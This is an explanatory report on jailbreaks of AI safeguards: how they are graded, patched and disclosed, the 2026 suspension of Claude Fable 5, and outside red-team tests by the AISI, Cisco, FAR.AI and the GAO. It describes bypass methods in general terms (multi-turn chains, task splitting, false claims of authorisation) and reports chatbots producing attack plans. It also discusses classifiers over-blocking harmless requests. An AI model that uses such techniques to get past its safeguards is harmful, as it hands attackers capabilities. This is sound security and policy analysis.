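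Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A developer grading a report therefore has to test weaker models and existing tools as well as its own model. The grade can also change before the patch is ready, since publishing the technique makes it easier to obtain.

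This scale covers only computer security. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) that the proposed system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

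Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade reports about their own products, even if they use a shared scale. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* uses an internal rubric and leaves the decision to the company's sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. The two want developers to publish their rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. Anthropic's rule against lowering a grade offers only limited protection, because the company also chooses the scores that set the minimum.

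### From a stopgap to a trained filter

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it did not specify what the mitigations would be. One quick option is to widen the classifier's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. This needs no new training data, but the classifier will block more harmless requests until the company has a more precise fix.

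*Rapid Response* was the first systematic test of how well such a fix could work when a developer has seen only a few examples. It covered six kinds of jailbreak, including one that escalates over several turns. For each kind, the researchers gave a language model one or more successful examples and had it summarise the method, then write imitations aimed at other harmful goals. They called this proliferation and made 1,000 attempts per kind. They used the imitations, together with harmless requests from real users, to build five defences for GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

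The best defence was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks the user's input. After one observed example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. It cut the rate by 93.6% for variants that the researchers had altered in ways the examples did not cover.

In another defence, a language model wrote text patterns to match the jailbreaks, much like an elaborate keyword filter. This reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than fifteenfold but did much worse on the variants. A developer could use such patterns as a stopgap while training a classifier.

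Most of the classifier's gain came from the variety of the imitations. When the researchers trained it only on the observed examples, repeated until the training set was just as large, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests. With the full set of imitations, the rate was about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less, as the strongest model they tried lowered the rate by about 40% compared with the weakest.

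The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test probably understates the increase somewhat, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection, WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier had probably become better suited to that collection.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not adapt their test attacks to the patch. They warn that attackers who learn how the defence works might design around it, and later tests of other defences against adaptive attackers support that concern. Fast patching also depends on the developer noticing the first successful jailbreaks, and on those jailbreaks doing little damage. It works better against threats that require many exchanges with the model than against those where one answer is enough to do harm.

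Mrinank Sharma, one of the researchers, later led the work on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which also learn from generated examples but start from written rules. The Fable 5 patch is more like rapid response because Anthropic trained a classifier to target one reported technique, though its announcement does not describe the training data. In reply to Google's claim that fixes take long-term work, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence supports them if a fix means a filter for known kinds of jailbreak, but Google's claim is more plausible if it means removing the underlying weakness from the model.

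### Testing and releasing the patch

Before releasing a patch, the developer needs to know how many harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic admitted that its new Fable 5 classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and said it would keep refining it. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's separate biology classifier to flag many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

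Wrongly blocked requests can add up over many patches. If each of 20 patches blocked a different 0.01% of harmless requests, together they would block 0.2%, four times the refusal rate Anthropic measured for the classifier system that used the least compute. A developer who tests each patch only against the previous version could miss the total, so it makes sense to compare against a fixed baseline as well.

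Developers disclose little about how long they take to patch a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee they will act on a finding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release, so he has seen more of the process than most outsiders. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to publish how long fixes take for each model.

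A fix can also disappear when the developer releases a new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. A developer can guard against this by keeping all confirmed jailbreaks and testing each new release on them. For prompt chains, an automated attacker that pursues the same goal and adapts to the new model's replies would be a better test than a saved conversation.

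Outsiders do some of the retesting. Anthropic gives its bounty participants free access to its latest model with the current classifiers, and has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses.

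### Bug bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks in biology, and both have raised their rewards. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. Under the earlier terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, only the first person to succeed could receive the full reward.

| Programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
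|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A new universal jailbreak of safeguards not yet released | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five biological questions without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
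| OpenAI, from July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biological challenge | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, ongoing | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |

A bounty's terms affect what it can reveal. In its 2025 and April 2026 contests, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that worked from a clean chat, which gave testers little reason to look for chains. The 2025 contest also offered a smaller prize of $10,000 to the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a generalised technique, which leaves more room for chains. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

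Anthropic has published detailed results from its earlier bounties, including the number of vulnerabilities testers found in each version of its classifiers. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement gives the new reward but no results from the GPT-5.5 contest.

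A bounty makes a model safer only if the developer can deal with what people submit. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. They advise developers to fix known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more.

### Accounts, linked sessions and verified users

Even if a patched filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer suspends accounts after ten blocked messages, the chance falls to about 10% per account, and the attacker needs several accounts to make all 50 attempts.

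Judging accounts only by their number of blocked messages would be unfair to specialists. Someone whose harmless messages trigger the filter 0.05% of the time would send about 20,000 before reaching ten blocks, while a security researcher with a 5% rate would reach ten after about 200. Account reviewers therefore need to consider what the messages were about and who sent them, as well as how many were blocked.

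Suspensions also work only if they are hard to evade. OpenAI has a public bounty for safety flaws, and it pays people who report ways to get around account bans or manipulate the signals it uses to decide whether to trust an account. Unlike most jailbreaks, a flaw in the ban system usually has a definite fix.

Legitimate testers can look like attackers. Anthropic requires bounty participants to create their accounts with a HackerOne email address, which should make authorised testing easier to recognise. Independent researchers have less protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

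Developers cannot always tell from a request's text whether they should allow it. Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, as high-risk dual use. The same request may be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it and what authorisation they have. Fable 5 blocks this work until Anthropic can better limit it to trustworthy users. Verified access, such as the Mythos programme and OpenAI's programmes for defenders, lets a developer filter public requests strictly while still giving professionals the same help.

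A harmful task divided into harmless parts is the hardest kind of jailbreak to patch with an ordinary filter. A classifier trained on the individual parts would learn to block innocent questions, and proliferation would make this worse by generating thousands more of them. The developer instead has to train or adjust a monitor that judges linked requests together. In tests with simulated users, Brown and colleagues showed that such a monitor can improve detection considerably, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved that it has limits against attackers whose accounts the service cannot link.

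### Whether to publish

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the AI Security Institute and the NCSC considered how far software disclosure practices suit jailbreaks. They broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting weaknesses in safeguards. They thought these could encourage responsible disclosure and keep safeguards effective after release. They left open how public the programmes should be and how developers should handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

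Anthropic and OpenAI keep their biological bounties confidential. Anthropic requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings. The obvious reason is that a published jailbreak could help an attacker before the developer patches it. Secrecy is also easier to justify here than in software, because a reworded version may still work after the patch and other models may remain vulnerable. Journalists sometimes accept this reasoning too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes government testers getting instructions for a lethal mixture from an AI system, which The New York Times agreed not to name.

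Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that permanent secrecy protects companies' reputations more than the public. Policymakers cannot tell how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond, and researchers may be unable to warn a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Anthropic asks researchers who find ordinary security flaws to report them separately to every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that restrictive agreements may lead some people to post their jailbreaks publicly or sell them. Both have reported jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but the agreements' wording supports their main complaint.

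Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is already more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5 rather than to the severity of the risks. The difference may also have a practical reason, since defenders can often fix a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes but can't similarly fix people's vulnerability to a biological weapon.

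Delayed publication is the usual compromise in software security. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center has taken reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same system. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and some may be reluctant. Legal scholars have warned that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence.

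A fixed deadline works less well for jailbreaks, because some will have no complete fix when it expires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal largely avoids this problem. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and tell governments and other affected developers earlier. This seems better than permanent silence or full publication, because the case for secrecy is strong for the prompts but much weaker for the jailbreak's existence, its severity and how long the developer took to patch it.

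## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, Amazon reported a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Developers and governments had no agreed way to grade jailbreaks at the time. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

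### The launch and its safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive work. Because Fable 5 was available to the public, the case for releasing it depended on its safeguards.

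In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic later described four categories of request that it trains the classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
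| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, managing software patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS points out that, according to Fable 5's model card, the institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent tasks within days.

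### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on interviews with people on several sides, reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

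Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has not confirmed these accounts. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

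The directive barred only foreign nationals. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has regularly sent such notices about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on very shaky legal ground because Congress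 had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems that people use remotely.

### What each side said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, called the jailbreak narrow. It said the demonstration the company had reviewed exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

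Anthropic's fuller account on 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, and that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI models.

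Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The White House adviser David Sacks said the warning came from a highly credible partner that both sides trusted. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

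An official also told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. This probably explains why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not persuade the government. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else the same method might get from a much stronger model. That worry is reasonable, because a method that finds easy flaws might also find hard ones. A request to look for flaws can also be worded the same way whatever the code contains.

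Even so, the public evidence favours Anthropic's account. The government published no case in which the method produced something only a Mythos-class model could produce, and Anthropic reported none after reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon. Anthropic's description of the output as routine defensive work is less convincing for the exploit code, since its own categories class exploit development as high-risk use.

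The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes wider fears about China obtaining or copying the model. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic's growing list of Mythos users had damaged trust. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon had bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks denied any link between the order and Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

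### How severe a jailbreak has to be

The difference between a narrow and a universal jailbreak mattered because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. A universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards would in effect have given the public Mythos 5. A narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour and leaves the rest of the safeguards working, so a developer can usually patch it.

Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that the government was insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic's argument is a strong objection to that reported demand, because security experts know of no way to build such safeguards.

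A jailbreak's breadth does not determine how dangerous it is. A narrow method that reliably produced attacks on unknown flaws in widely used software could do more harm than a universal jailbreak of a weak model. Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same things therefore supports its case better than the label "narrow" does. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted after the dispute, a jailbreak that gives attackers no added capability gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. That rule suits Anthropic's position in June, but it is sensible because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another.

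While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government assess jailbreaks on four criteria similar to Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could obtain the method, and whether it works only in a single turn or also in multi-turn conversations and long agent tasks. CNAS calls this last criterion "depth", and Anthropic's scale doesn't score it separately. Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to limiting access to verified users or ending public access.

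These checks would have addressed the main factual dispute over Fable 5 before the order went out. The best argument for acting first is that the government can reverse a short suspension but cannot undo a major cyberattack. However, the order reportedly came with no public test that Anthropic could meet to end it. Stokel-Walker (2026) also points out, in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that the same tools help defenders and attackers, so a shutdown takes them away from people protecting systems too. Withdrawing a model seems justified when a jailbreak provides a serious capability that attackers cannot get elsewhere and no faster measure can contain it. The public evidence about Fable 5 did not show that the jailbreak provided such a capability.

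### The talks and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but these had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI called the process "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and jointly develop a way to judge future jailbreaks.

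On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. None of these commitments defines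 how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic wants such rules in regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

### What the patch does

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says the government's researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

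The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested or how much they varied. Even if the classifier blocked every attempt, a tester would need about 300 independent ones to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A larger test of the same technique would make the estimate more precise but would not show how well the classifier handles new variants. A classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples, and an attacker who rewrites the technique after each block looks for places where that boundary is wrong. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, even the best patch was less effective against altered variants than against the kinds of attack it had learned from, although no attacker was adapting to the patch. The Fable 5 figure is therefore good evidence that copying Amazon's method no longer works, but weak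 evidence that modified versions would also fail.

The patch probably prevented little direct harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, although it has its own cyber safeguards. The patch is more useful as a precaution against someone using the method to reach abilities that only the stronger model has.

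This precaution caused more false alarms for legitimate users during coding and debugging, tasks that Anthropic classes as benign. The company did not publish how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the added disruption against the benefit.

### Changes from August to November

Anthropic then began to narrow the safeguards. On 6 August it started rolling out an updated biology classifier. In the company's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model with the update.

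The main change to the cyber safeguards came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new model is allowed to find software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs still go to Opus models. Less than three months after the shutdown, Anthropic was therefore openly offering most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get, which fits its argument that the behaviour was low-risk.

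Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The announcement also calls this 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from allowing a task that Anthropic used to block, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Two outside organisations and the security firm Gray Swan tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In June it had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is a different claim because a broad jailbreak with a modest capability gain might not count as critical.

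Security professionals still triggered the filters often. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page updated during the autumn, warns them to expect frequent switches to Opus even on routine cyber tasks. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's messages, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on Opus by default. A user who switches back may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the history. Checking the history helps against jailbreak chains, but it also lets one mistaken block affect the rest of a harmless session.

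Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Both claims could be true if the classifiers have become more precise, but a lower block rate in ordinary use doesn't show how well they resist jailbreak attempts.

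## Outside tests and recorded misuse, 2025 to 2026

Most published evidence about safeguards comes from their developers. Between December 2025 and November 2026, two government bodies, a security company and a non-profit published tests, and their results seem to conflict. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, while the non-profit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of its four models. US government investigators got attack plans from all four chatbots they tried.

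### A fortyfold rise in effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading AI systems. In its safeguard tests, the institute's staff work with developers and pose as attackers. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The loss of ability that other researchers measured in jailbroken models therefore offers little protection against expert attackers.

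One comparison suggests that jailbreaks for biological misuse can become much harder to find. The institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system. Breaking the newer one required a new universal jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times the effort. The institute credits additional safety training, real-time monitoring and developers' work to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

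This comparison covers only two unnamed systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains. The two times also measure different things, since it took ten minutes to reuse someone else's jailbreak and seven hours to develop a new one. If someone published the newer jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes to reuse it, until the developer patched it. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

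Progress was uneven elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and a model could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology. Biological misuse may be easier to block because fewer harmless requests resemble it. In some cases the institute's testers didn't need a jailbreak because the model answered the harmful request directly.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

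In February 2026 the institute also reported that an automated attack could get past classifiers of the kind that leading developers use.

### Fifteen models under single-turn and multi-turn attack

While the institute measures how long experts take to break a complete system, Cisco measured how often attacks succeed on the model alone, with no system prompt or product filters. Its May 2026 study covered 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

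Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were both more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single-turn ones, as described earlier. The difference was much larger for Gemini 3 Pro, whose attack success rate rose from 18.10% in single-turn tests to 73.35% in multi-turn tests. But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better, and Nova Lite's rate fell by 34.74 percentage points. Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate of the 15 models, while Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models.

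Multi-turn attacks were not always harder to resist than single prompts, as in the comparison that Ingebretsen described. A buyer who compared models only on single-turn results would often choose the wrong one for long conversations. Within each broad attack strategy, the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 89 points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

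Cisco also tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points. This comparison covers only one model, but it is unusually well controlled because nothing else in the test changed. Two apps built on the same model could therefore differ greatly in safety if one developer turned reasoning off, perhaps to save time or money, and users might never know.

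Cisco sells AI security products, which is a reason to be wary of its more alarming language, but this matters less when comparing models, since all 15 faced the same tests. The larger problem is that the rates are hard to interpret, because the prompts covered a wide range of content. The single-turn failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so an 11% success rate across the prompts does not mean an 11% chance of getting help with a weapon.

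The multi-turn figure is also the share of attacks that succeeded. Each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Cisco recommends that developers publish multi-turn results by type of strategy with each release, and that someone review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

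FAR.AI measured the cost of an attack in dollars for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

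| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber alone, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some of the jailbreaks' components came from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI argues that the safety of all these services depends heavily on the weakest one, because an attacker who fails on one model can try another. This is convincing for models with similar abilities, but less so when the best-defended model is also much more capable, because an attacker who switches to another model then gets worse help.

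The $14,000 figure estimates what an attacker would have to spend with this particular toolkit. It does not cover someone who works by hand or learns from each failure. FAR.AI says its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also withheld some attacks from the test. Fable 5's testing before launch shows how much the attacker matters. The AI Security Institute jailbroke it within hours, according to its model card.

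The leaderboard result is also consistent with the jailbreak that led to the US government's June directive. Anthropic called that jailbreak narrow, and a method that unlocks one kind of task can fall well short of FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold. In August, Fable 5 also scored 98.01 in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the security vendor F5's index of resistance to common attacks. This agrees with FAR.AI's result but, like that result, is evidence about common attacks rather than expert ones.

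FAR.AI's announcement does not report over-refusal, so a developer could raise its model's price on the leaderboard by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block more of these requests. The leaderboard would be more useful to buyers if it gave both the price and the over-refusal rate.

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a proposed *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which lists the attacks that any leading model should withstand. Meeting it requires only defences that some developers already use in their products. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it is open to attacks that competitors have already dealt with. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI services they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

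The main argument for such a standard is that developers cannot reasonably call it impossible to meet. Its weakness is that developers may train against the listed attacks and leave similar ones open, as happened with the early patches for role-play prompts. FAR.AI's plan to keep raising the standard should help, as should any attacks it keeps private. The standard supports the conclusion that known defences can stop the known attacks FAR.AI used. This is more limited than FAR.AI's statement that all of this is fixable, because nobody has shown that these defences would stop an expert who adapts to them.

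### The covert tests by the US government

In most of these tests, the companies knew that someone was examining their models, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested public chatbots covertly. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, it picked two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Investigators prompted each platform for a plan and checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of those experts commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department,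 according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four platforms produced, in less than 12 hours each, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including specific targets. The safeguards on every platform reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

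GAO's design leaves several questions open:

- It tested each platform once, so it cannot show how often an attempt would succeed. Even if the four tests were a random sample of similar attempts, four successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%.
- It tested each platform on only one scenario and identified the results only by letter. Nobody can use them to rank the companies.
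- It did not test biological, chemical or cyber misuse, where developers concentrate their strictest safeguards.
- It checked whether the information was sound, which is different from testing whether an untrained person could use it.

GAO says the information the chatbots gave was not new, but they turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That could matter a great deal to an attacker. However, the agency's summary gives no result for a comparison group that had only a search engine, so how much time the chatbots saved is uncertain.

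All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. But Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous", ABC News reported. The tests support the narrower claim that a determined user could get a plan from each of these services in spring 2026. They cannot show whether the later changes would have stopped the same investigators.

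An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN found similar weaknesses on more services. In November and December 2025, they tested ten chatbots using 18 scenarios and fake user profiles, some of them for minors. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that most of the chatbots would help plan violent attacks. Because the two tests agree, it is less likely that GAO's results were due to chance, although the center campaigns against online harm and is not neutral.

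### What attackers have actually done

Unlike tests, which show what attackers could do with enough effort, records of misuse show what some of them chose to do. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs. The analysis found mostly plain claims of permission, in which the user tells the model that the work is authorised.

Honest security professionals say the same thing, so better detection of elaborate jailbreaks would not help much. The logs therefore strengthen the case for verified access, and they are some evidence that the low-budget, unskilled attacker in FAR.AI's test is realistic.

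An attacker who gets past a model's refusals can do serious damage. Senator Hassan's office published a letter from US senators that asked for a reply by January 2026 and described cyberattacks in which someone had used Claude to find internal services, map networks and identify valuable systems. The senators wrote that several of the attacks succeeded and that the attacks were autonomous, meaning that the model did much of the work itself. A safeguard on such an agent has to assess a long series of actions, many of which would also appear in an authorised security test.

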